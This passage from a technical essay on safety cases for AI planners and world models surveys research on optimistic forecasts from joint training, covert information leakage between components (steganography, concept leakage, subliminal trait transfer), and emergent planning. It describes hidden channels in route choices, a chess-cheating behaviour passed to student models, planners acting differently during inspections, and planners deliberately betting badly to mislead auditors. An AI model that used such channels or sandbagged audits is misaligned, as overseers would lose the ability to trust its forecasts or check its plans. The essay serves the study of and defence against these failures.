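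He and colleagues also removed the learned move suggestions that normally guide the search, so that it explored all actions evenly. To isolate the world model, they replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with simulated play. In pole balancing, this search worked to some extent, though much worse than a search using the true rules. In the other two games it failed completely. With the suggestions, the search stayed closer to actions on which the model was more accurate.

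MuZero's policy therefore steers it away from some of its model's errors, so joint training can make the combined system less prone to model exploitation. But the model is less useful to anyone else. A verifier has to evaluate plans that a good policy would avoid, and the model's errors are largest on those plans. The experiments used small games, and He and colleagues caution against generalizing to systems with additional training objectives.

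Tying the model to observations may have little downside. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* describes a version of MuZero that also learned to predict what it would see. The model became slightly more accurate, and the agent's behaviour changed little.

### Dreamer's separate lessons

The Dreamer agents show how designers can keep most of the planner's influence out of the world model. In DreamerV2, the world model learns from recorded play to reconstruct images and to predict future states, rewards and the ends of episodes. Its parameters then stay fixed while two smaller networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward, train on 15-step sequences generated by the world model. Gradients can pass through the world model to the actor, but they don't change the world model's parameters. In the corridor example, q would stay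 at 0.7. The actor still influences the world model because its play becomes the next training data, but the world model learns to match what happened in that play.

Reward prediction is harder to classify. The reward on a recorded step is a fact, and predicting it correctly doesn't make a forecast optimistic. But training the model to predict reward influences which features it keeps. *DreamFormer* (2026) criticizes several later agents for including rewards in world-model training, because this ties the model's internal representation to a single objective and restricts what policies can learn from it.

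Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, measured how much such signals matter in DreamerV3, where gradients from predicting rewards and values shape the world model's representations. On 14 tasks, they blocked either these gradients or those from reconstructing the agent's observations, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. For this kind of agent, a world model that learns mainly from observations seems both good engineering and easier to defend in a safety case.

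### Optimism by design

In Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), *Mismatched No More*, the model and the policy share a single objective, so that any improvement to one also helps the other. The mathematics shows exactly how the world model changes. If p(τ) is the true probability of a whole run τ and R(τ) is its total reward, the best world model under the shared objective gives that run the probability

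q*(τ) = p(τ) R(τ) / Σ p(τ′) R(τ′)

where the sum covers all possible runs. Runs with high rewards become more likely in the model than in reality. Suppose the robot's reward is inversely proportional to its trip time, so that a 2-minute trip earns six times as much as a 12-minute one. The probability of a clear corridor rises from 0.70 to 0.7 × 6 / (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1), or about 0.93.

The experiments show this optimism. In a simple grid, random gusts pushed the agent in every direction equally, but in the learned model they pushed it towards the goal. In a robot task, the learned model moved a puck towards the gripper before the gripper had touched it. The humanoid robot that Amigo and colleagues trained had exploited a similar flaw, a box that slid towards its hand. That flaw arose by accident and the search found it, but in these experiments the training objective favours such flaws.

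Eysenbach and colleagues counter this optimism with a second network, a classifier that learns to distinguish real transitions from imagined ones. The policy loses reward for transitions that look unreal. They prove that, with an ideal classifier, the corrected score never exceeds the policy's real result, measured on a logarithmic scale. An optimistic model can therefore support a cautious estimate if the correction is applied, but a verifier that read only the model's forecasts would be misled.

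The correction also discouraged exploration in the larger robot tasks, so Eysenbach and colleagues dropped it from the policy's reward there. On three movement tasks, the resulting method matched a standard method that trains its model separately, and it beat that method on four manipulation tasks. On one task, the standard method's value estimates became very large, which suggests that its policy was exploiting the model even though the model had been trained only for accuracy.

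### Forecasts rewarded for a good verdict

Language-model guards now use joint training too. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train a guard that watches an AI agent and tries to stop it before it does harm. One model does two jobs. It writes a short forecast of where the agent's work is heading, then reads the forecast and judges whether the work is safe. The reward for a forecast is

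(1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness

Similarity measures how well the forecast matches a summary of what the agent did in a simulated run. Usefulness is the average score of the judgments that follow from the forecast, which are scored mostly on whether they reach the right verdict. The setting λ determines how much each counts.

Suppose an agent is about to email a confidential file to a stranger. An accurate forecast might score 0.9 for similarity and 0.6 for usefulness, because the judge sometimes lets the email pass. A forecast that the agent will leak the whole customer database might score 0.6 for similarity and 1.0 for usefulness. The accurate forecast scores higher when λ = 0, but when λ = 0.5 the exaggerated one scores higher, at 0.80 against 0.75.

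Xiong and colleagues compared several settings. The failure rates below are averages over three tests of agent safety, and the completion rates come from harmless tasks in one of those tests.

| Training | Attacks or unsafe runs that got through | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (similarity only) | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| λ = 0.25 | 7.8% | 56.7% |
| λ = 0.5 | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| λ = 0.75 | 3.4% | 46.4% |
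| λ = 1 (usefulness only) | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Forecasting and judging trained separately | 25.4% | 63.9% |

This is strong evidence that joint training can make a guard better, since training the two jobs separately more than tripled the failure rate. The forecasts also seem to have stayed fairly useful, because replacing them with true summaries of what followed lowered the failure rate only from 7.2% to 5.2%. But the comparison measures the guard's verdicts, not the accuracy of its forecasts, so it can't show whether the gain came partly from exaggeration.

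The pressure in JANUS also comes from a safer source than in the corridor example, because training rewards correct safety verdicts (those that agree with the labels of another language model, GPT-5.5) rather than plans that pass the check. The danger would come from reusing the forecasts elsewhere, such as giving them to a planner as probabilities or to a hospital manager as a description of what is about to happen.

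### Do modules keep their assigned jobs?

Research on *neural module networks* suggests that a component labelled "world model" won't necessarily keep modelling the world just because the architecture gives it that role. Neural module networks answer questions by chaining small networks, each with an assigned job. To check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, for example, one module is meant to find the dogs and another to pick out the black ones.

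In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Sanjay Subramanian and colleagues found that networks built from such modules could answer accurately even when the modules' intermediate outputs differed from what their tasks required. Training the modules directly on their intermediate tasks, along with some design changes, made them much more faithful with little loss of accuracy.

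*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), by Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie, used artificial tasks built from known rules, so the correct division of labour was known in advance. Modular systems had advantages, but those that learned their own division end to end did not perform as well as a correct division allowed.

Neither study tested planners with world models, but the same cause applies to them. A loss on the final result is the same whether the intermediate steps are correct or contain errors that cancel out. If the robot's world model outputs 0.9 when the correct value is 0.7, and its planner learns to subtract 0.2, the robot behaves correctly, but anyone else who reads the 0.9 will be misled. Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem when they train perception, prediction and planning end to end.

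Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent with one shared network, is a more recent example. Hafner and colleagues note that if developers let the whole network keep learning during reinforcement learning, they must also keep training it on prediction, imitation and reward to preserve those functions. Wang and colleagues recommend classifying such combined systems by how their functions depend on one another rather than by the visible boundaries between modules.

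### What freezing and blocking leave open

Engineers have three common ways to keep the task loss from changing the world model. They can *freeze* the world model, fixing its parameters once it is trained and before the planner starts to learn. They can *block the gradient* at the interface with an operation that passes q forward unchanged but returns a slope of zero, so the product in the fourth training step is zero. Or they can give each component a *separate loss* that adjusts only that component's parameters. Any of these brings the corridor prediction back to 0.7. A weaker remedy is to keep both losses on the world model but cut the weight on q from 0.4 to 0.04, which leaves the prediction at 0.72.

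Training the two parts separately harms some systems much more than others. In Dreamer 4, unfreezing the shared network brought only small additional benefits and took more computing power. In JANUS, separate training did serious damage. A developer therefore can't assume that separate training will do little harm, or use the harm it did in one system to justify not using it in another.

Freezing a world model prevents later training from changing it, but doesn't remove a bias it has already learned. A frozen model also becomes less accurate when the planner reaches new situations, so engineers may have to retrain it, as they did for the robot that learned to lift a box.

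Lambert and colleagues tried a compromise in which the task determines where the model has to be accurate, but not what it should predict. They gave more weight to situations close to those an expert would encounter, which improved pole balancing when data was limited. For the robot, this weighting would make the 0.7 more precise without making it larger. It would also leave the model less accurate in places the planner seldom visits, such as the passage with the swing doors, so the model's errors would still depend on the goal. The method also requires knowing the best route in advance, which is rarely possible in real tasks.

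None of these remedies prevents selection, and even a single choice can shift a forecast noticeably. Suppose 20 copies of the world model, all trained on the trip log alone, give forecasts for the fast corridor that scatter around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the engineers keep the copy that forecasts the shortest trips, its forecast will average about 0.79, or about 0.83 if they choose from 100 copies. Comparing real trips instead would remove this optimistic bias, but it wouldn't distinguish a copy that forecasts 0.7 from one that forecasts 0.9, because the robot takes the same corridor with both.

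Developers face the same choice with *checkpoints*, the copies of a model saved at different stages of training. In Lambert and colleagues' pole-balancing experiments, reward and accuracy peaked at very different stages, so the two criteria would pick different checkpoints. Choosing a setting such as λ by the guard's final performance has the same effect. Repeated selection can also change a model a great deal. The search that cut the reward from 176 to 98 used only trial and selection, without gradients.

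A team can reduce this influence by choosing the checkpoint according to its prediction errors on unseen trips, before connecting a planner. But if the planner then performs badly, the team will probably change something and try again, and each retry again selects for the planner's success. Only a stricter scheme such as consequence-invariant training, which never selects a predictor for what its predictions bring about, would forbid this altogether.

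## What can pass through a learned interface that nobody intended?

Engineers can avoid training the world model on the planner's success, but the two components still have to exchange messages. These messages can carry information that their designers didn't intend, and a component trained on enough of them can learn to use that information. This leakage can occur even when the components share no weights and no gradient passes between them.

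### Ten bits in a choice of route

Engineers measure what a channel can carry in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. If a component can send any of N messages that the receiver can tell apart, each message carries at most

log₂ N bits

Suppose a delivery robot passes ten junctions on each trip and can turn left or right at each one, which gives it 1,024 possible routes. If all of them pass the safety check and take equally long, the planner's choice of route can carry 10 bits, with each turn standing for a 1 or a 0. Over 40 trips a day that makes 400 bits, enough for 50 characters of plain text. An auditor who examined every route would find nothing wrong.

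The capacity is an upper limit. If the planner chooses route i with probability pᵢ, its choice carries at most the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For a planner that takes one route 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the others, H is about 1.5 bits. An auditor can estimate H from past trips, but a planner that later changes how it chooses routes can use the full 10 bits.

Information can also leak through the content of a message. The robot's world model returns a probability rounded to two decimals, which holds less than seven bits. If it returned seven decimals, the extra digits could carry information unrelated to the corridor. Finally, information can leak through data that one component produces and engineers later use to train the other. In each case the receiver has to be able to decode the information, but training can produce a code without anyone designing it.

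### Black dots on a grey roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found such a code in a system that translates between two kinds of picture. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Both have to produce realistic pictures, and training also penalizes the error after a round trip:

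‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. G restored details that the map didn't visibly show, such as roof colours and single trees. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, and G then reproduced the dots precisely. G was using a faint pattern in the map that people couldn't see. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, and so did ordinary JPEG compression.

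Nobody rewarded F for concealment. The round-trip penalty favoured maps from which G could recover the details, but the realism requirement ruled out visible details, so F learned to encode them invisibly. As training went on, the networks also adapted to each other, so that smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues therefore advise caution with any training loss that runs through several networks in a row, as it does when a planner and a world model are trained end to end. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) reports similar faint signals in other systems with round-trip losses.

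Adding noise is one remedy. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) describes another, which is to feed the fine detail directly to the last stage of the network so that training does not favour hiding it. Likewise, if the delivery robot's planner needs to know how wide a corridor is, a labelled field for the width is safer than joint training that might encode it in the decimals of a probability.

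### What a concept score contains besides the concept

Researchers have studied leakage most closely in *concept bottleneck models*, which are meant to pass on only concepts that people have named. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one network turns an X-ray into scores for concepts such as "bone spurs", and a second network predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. This setup is close to a world model that sends information to a planner in human terms.

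In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) narrowed this interface to a single concept. A predictor that received the concept's true value had an average error between 0.59 and 0.80 on the severity scale, depending on the concept. When the two networks trained jointly, the error was between 0.44 and 0.50. The learned score predicted severity better than the true concept did, so it must have contained other information about severity. When the networks trained independently, the errors stayed close to those from the true concept.

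A first network can pass on unintended information even when it is trained without reference to the second network's task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, whether the digit was a four and whether it was a five. Neither the training data nor the test data contained any fours or fives, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. They then froze this network and used a second one to predict from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. If the scores had carried only the intended concepts, the second network would have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores still varied with the digit's appearance, and the second network could use that variation.

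The difference is what the second network learned from. In the independent training that Margeloiu and colleagues tested, it learned from true concept values, so it could not learn what else the scores contained. Mahinpei and colleagues trained their second network on the scores themselves. Training the planner and world model separately therefore keeps the planner's goals from shaping the world model, but a planner trained on the world model's outputs can still learn to use information in them that the designers did not intend.

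*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the leak in bits:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ the detailed scores. The formula gives how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the answer once the concepts are known. In the digit test, the concepts leave a full bit of uncertainty about whether the digit is odd or even, and guesses that are right 69% of the time imply a leak of at least 0.11 bits per picture. This is a small amount, but a planner may query its world model thousands of times.

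Extra true information usually makes a planner better, but it is a problem in davidad's architecture, which allows the planner to know only what the formal model contains so that it cannot exploit the model's errors. Extra information would also be a problem if the decimals reflected whether an inspector was on the ward, because a planner trained on them could learn to behave differently during inspections.

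The obvious fix, limiting each concept to yes or no, can reduce the unintended information that gets through, but a long list of such answers can still carry a lot. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this fix brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial data in which the concepts carried no information about the answer. Margeloiu and colleagues used a set of bird pictures with 112 yes-or-no concepts and 200 species. Naming a species takes 7.6 bits, and the concepts can carry up to 112. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about a picture.

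### Measuring leaks and closing them

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two scores. One measures how much more a learned concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does, and the other measures how much more it reveals about the other concepts. Low scores can be misleading. When *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied them to four designs, an energy-based model scored 0.0017 for leakage about the answer, against 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. Its score was low because it predicted the answer from the picture instead of its concepts, so the information bypassed the interface.

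In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) measure leakage as the share of uncertainty about unlisted features that the internal representation removes. They also penalize any information in a concept's score that the true concept doesn't explain. On MPI3D, a set of simple images, the penalty cut leakage from 28.1% to zero, but accuracy at the task fell from 99.9% to 24.9% because the listed concepts weren't enough to determine the answer. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, it cut leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. A hospital corridor is more like the photographs, so the penalty may not reduce leakage much there.

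A newer test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces each picture's concept labels with another picture's and retrains the system. The labels then carry no information about the picture, so accuracy above chance points to a leak. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier design that passes on continuous activations leaked strongly. Auditors could shuffle the corridor records in the same way, retrain the planner, and check whether it still avoids the beds.

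Some researchers think the effort to remove leaks has gone too far. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that people can rarely list every concept that matters, so a system without leaks will often work badly. A bird classifier that used 22 concepts and was trained to avoid leaks was right 47.6% of the time. One that also had 500 unlabelled values was right 73.3% of the time and recognized the concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a leak benign if the extra information is separate from the part of the representation that people adjust, so that correcting a concept still has the expected effect.

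That argument works well for a bird classifier, and perhaps for a medical one that a doctor supervises. It doesn't transfer easily to a safety case that limits what the planner may know, because an auditor can't read 500 unlabelled values. Espinosa Zarlenga regards the safety worries about leakage as legitimate.

### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to owls, they trained a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now tended to name the owl. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

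Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that is a copy of the same model acquires a similar shift when it learns to imitate those numbers, and the shift makes it love owls too. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing, the resulting numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. Training a model with different internals on the same numbers doesn't produce the same shift.

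Researchers still disagree about whether a shared origin is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small models whose history they could vary. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much that preference had risen in those students.

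| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect is far stronger when the teacher and student share an origin, but some transfer occurred without a shared origin. That advantage disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry much more information than the numbers it wrote. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to a training method that adjusts only a small add-on to the model, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all the weights.

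Skills and behaviours can pass this way, as well as preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions, and trained a student on the answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at computer chess wrote number sequences, and students trained to match its probabilities for those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Letter counting did not pass to a student built on a different base model from the teacher's. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, but have not established how much it matters in commercial training.

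### When planner and world model share a base model

Suppose a company builds the robot's planner and world model from two copies of one language model, then trains the world model to reproduce 10,000 of the planner's plans to teach it the format. The plans don't mention objectives or probabilities. But if the planner has learned a preference for the fast corridor, the world model could learn it too, and its forecasts might become biased in favor of that corridor.

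A filter would find nothing to remove. The company could also truthfully report that it had kept training separate, since no gradient, reward or selection based on the planner's success had reached the world model. Nobody has tested this exact case, and a fondness for owls is very different from a biased forecast. But the goal independence premise covers any influence of the planner's goals on the forecasts, so a safety case for such a system would have to rule this one out.

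The company can make the transfer less likely by training the world model on what the robot's sensors recorded instead of on what the planner wrote. The records still contain the planner's actions, but a world model that takes an action as given and predicts only the outcome is less likely to learn to imitate the planner than one that also learns to predict the actions, as Dreamer 4 did in one phase of its training. Using different base models for the planner and the world model also helps, though Tang and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't rule out the transfer.

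Checking a world model for an acquired trait takes more than asking it about the trait, because a trait learned from one kind of data can appear in another. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) passed preferences for animals to student models through number sequences. They found that the preferences also changed the pictures an image generator produced when it used a student to interpret requests. They also developed a way to identify the trait from a student's weights, which worked for nearly every student, including some whose pictures showed no trace of it. This method would need testing on biased forecasts before anybody relied on it to check a world model.

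### One answer or none

Ammann's reply to the critics of Guaranteed Safe AI describes a way to limit hidden messages in plans. The planner must submit proofs that its solution is correct and that no other solution is. An untrusted planner can then only give the answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit per task.

Across a thousand tasks, that could still add up to 1,000 bits, but the planner can use them only by refusing work, which people notice. If an investigation starts once the planner has declined 1% of its tasks, it can convey only about 0.08 bits per task, or 81 bits per thousand tasks. The proofs are also messages, and they can be long, so they should go only to the checking program.

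Some questions have only one correct answer, such as whether a formula is true or how far apart two wards are. When a question has several, designers can add a tie-break, for example by asking for the acceptable route that comes first alphabetically. A simple program can check every route when there are 1,024. But a hundred junctions give about 10³⁰ routes, and proving that no earlier route is acceptable can be much harder than proving that one particular route is.

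Asking for the fastest acceptable route would also often leave only one answer, but it would bring back the hard search that finds the world model's errors. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer specifications that a plan can satisfy completely. These reduce the optimization pressure, but they usually leave many acceptable plans, so more information can pass through the choice among them. An arbitrary rule for breaking ties avoids both problems where somebody can prove that the rule has been followed.

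Most large tasks have no single correct output. Programmers can write the same program in many ways, a hospital has many workable staff rotas, and anyone can reword an explanation. For these cases, Ammann proposes capping the entropy of the planner's choice. Designers could require departure times in whole minutes, fix the order of the steps and allow only eight standard routes, which leaves the planner three bits per trip in its choice of route. At that rate, smuggling out a one-megabyte program would take about 2.7 million trips. The cap does much less to prevent coordination, because a single bit can carry a signal whose meaning both sides have already learned.

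### Vectors, text, typed data and formal statements

The format of the interface largely decides how much of this an auditor can control.

| Interface | Example | Room for unintended information | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector | The 256 memory values that Ha and Schmidhuber's controller read at each step | Up to 4,096 bits, at 16 bits per value | Whether tests can extract particular facts, if someone thinks of testing for them |
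| Free text | An explanation with 50 places where either of two wordings would do | 50 bits besides the stated meaning | The stated meaning, but not why the writer chose those words |
| Typed data | A probability with two decimals | Less than 7 bits per answer | Every value, and whether it agrees with the trip log |
| Formal statement with proofs | The only acceptable route | 1 bit | Everything that the specification covers |

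Because people can read free text, it looks safer than it is. Rewording each message with a separate program should remove much of what the wording carries. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, paraphrasing or shuffling the training data destroys the subliminal signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. A developer would have to measure what rewording removes in its own system.

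Typed data is often the best compromise, provided the designers also limit the number of queries, because a thousand two-decimal answers can carry more than 6,000 bits. Designers can also limit what the sender knows, as Drexler recommends.

Narrow formats work for the delivery robot because its planner needs only a few numbers about two corridors. Meta's robot arm plans by comparing 360,448 predicted values with a picture of the goal. Replacing those values with typed data would require someone to list everything about a table and a gripper that could matter to a task, and the planner couldn't account for anything left off the list.

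## Can planning arise inside the world model, or a world model inside the planner?

A narrow interface limits what passes between the planner and the world model, but not what each of them learns to do. A planner can learn its own model of the world, and a world model can learn to plan. The names "planner" and "world model" would then no longer show where the predicting and planning happen. Researchers have good evidence that planners learn their own models, but much weaker evidence that predictors become planners with goals of their own.

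### Plans in a network that nobody built to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban-playing network that is *model-free*, meaning that its designers gave it no world model or search procedure. The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves.

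Bush and colleagues looked for plans with *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. For each square, a probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes had only 160 parameters each, too few to solve the puzzle themselves, and they did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles the network began with a short route and replaced it with a longer one when the short one was blocked. The routes also improved when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move.

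A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 where a box could be pushed along either a short or a long route. Then they altered the activations to erase the short route and mark the start of the long one. When they altered the last layer, the network solved 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels by the long route. With random changes of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

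Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed a similar network and found weights that encode how each move changes a box's position. These weights are part of a transition model, which a world model is supposed to supply. The network uses them to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. When they strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

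Sokoban is a favourable case for learning to plan, because it penalises players who don't plan and its grid matches the layout of these networks. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the separate search program it normally works with. On its own, the network suggests a move after a single pass over the board. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, since these probably require looking ahead.

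In each puzzle, the researchers replaced the activations on one square with activations from a slightly altered board. Doing this on the square where Leela's second move would land lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The same replacement on the most influential unrelated square lowered it only to about 37%. A simple probe could also predict the second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

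An internal plan doesn't always determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers had the right move but the final output did not. An auditor who trusted the internal plan would have mispredicted the network's move in every one. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but later layers shifted the output towards safer-looking moves, and most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counter this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

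### What a general agent must know

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities that govern its environment. The theorem applies beyond games like Sokoban and chess, but it concerns what an agent must know, not whether it plans.

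The proof relies on offering the agent bets. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the delivery robot's planner expects the fast corridor to be clear. The auditor sets a goal that the robot can achieve in two ways, and the robot must choose between them by turning left or right before its first visit to the corridor. Turning left achieves the goal if the corridor is clear on at most k of the next 100 visits, and turning right achieves it if the corridor is clear on more than k. If the corridor is clear 80% of the time, turning right is the better bet for every k up to 79, and turning left is better from 80 on. The auditor can therefore infer the 80% from the value of k at which the robot switches.

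A less capable agent switches less reliably, so the estimate p̂ can differ from the true probability p by as much as

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for the corridor is at most 0.06. Even a quite unreliable agent can reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

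The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can reach any state from any other and sees everything. The agent must choose its actions without randomness and stay within the failure rate on every goal used in the proof. Some of these conditions seem stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed some goals completely, but the reconstructed models still had low average errors.

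Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and do well only on average, and also shows that agents with a limited view of their surroundings need a kind of memory that tracks what they can't see. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, but only for goals that refer to the real state of the world. If the robot's goal is a clear camera picture instead of a clear corridor, it can succeed without knowing about beds that the camera misses. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to act quickly, because the proof sets no time limit.

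None of this shows that an agent uses its model to plan. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a model at all, and Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to infer the probabilities from its choices. The model can also leave out rare events. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a patient steps out of a certain doorway. Even for an agent that handles 10,001 sub-goals in a row with δ = 0.1, the permitted error is 0.00015, which is larger than that probability, so the agent could treat the danger as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

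Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger limit in *World Models in Pieces*. An imperfect agent of a common kind will fall below any fixed standard on some goal if the goals can be long enough. An agent's knowledge is therefore reliable only in places, and an auditor has to establish where. Their method certifies one transition at a time, such as what happens when the robot enters the fast corridor. They show that, outside the certified transitions, a model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real world.

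### The model that the auditors never opened

A safety case that audits only the official world model can therefore miss the forecasts behind a plan. Suppose the official model shows the passage behind the operating theatres as empty and safe, but the planner has learned from experience that doors open into it. If the planner's objective penalizes collisions, this knowledge makes the robot safer, because it will avoid the passage. But if a collision would serve the objective, the planner could use the same knowledge to choose a dangerous plan that passes the check.

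This matters most for davidad's architecture, which requires the formal model to be the planner's only source of information. A planner trained entirely inside the formal model would satisfy that rule. By the theorem, its policy would then encode an approximate copy of the formal model, including its mistakes. A planner built from a pretrained language model would break the rule from the start, because it would already contain a good deal of information about hospital doors. The goal independence and sole channel premises could both hold while forecasts for the submitted plans still missed dangers much more often than the auditors thought.

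Guaranteed Safe AI is less affected, because its check never relied on how the planner arrived at a plan. But the auditors can't treat the official forecast as the planner's reason. The forecast "Fast corridor, 0.80 clear" may correctly describe the corridor and have nothing to do with why the planner chose it.

Richens and colleagues see an opportunity here, because the models people can extract should become more accurate as agents become more capable. Auditors could offer the planner the corridor bets and compare its switching point with the official 0.80. A switch at 50 would show it was acting on a different forecast. The comparison works only if the planner tries to win the bets. If it deliberately bet badly, it would violate the theorem's main assumption, and the auditors would recover a false model.

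### Predicting a porter without becoming one

A hospital's world model has to predict the behavior of porters, who make plans. Whether a bed will block the corridor at noon may depend on whether a porter intends to empty a ward before lunch. To forecast this well, the model has to represent the porter's goal and work out how the porter will pursue it. The model can do this without having the same goal, just as a security guard can work out how a thief would rob the pharmacy without wanting the drugs.

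The world model would itself be a planner if it selected its forecasts partly for the effects they would have. The causal test for agency checks whether it does this.

Leela shows how a predictor can learn to do what a planner does. Sandmann and colleagues explain that engineers train its network to predict how often the search program visits each move. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied is thus a predictor of a planner, and it learned to look ahead. But looking ahead improves its predictions of good chess moves, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the network uses this ability for anything else.

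Language models also start as predictors, in their case of text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that finding a future word in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model is planning. A model that always wrote the same word would pass that test. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to write a particular later word and to choose earlier words that lead up to that word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can find from information that the model uses.

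In one experiment, models had to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right in most cases, and the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made the models worse at choosing "an". Amplifying these features in cases that a model had got wrong improved its answers a great deal.

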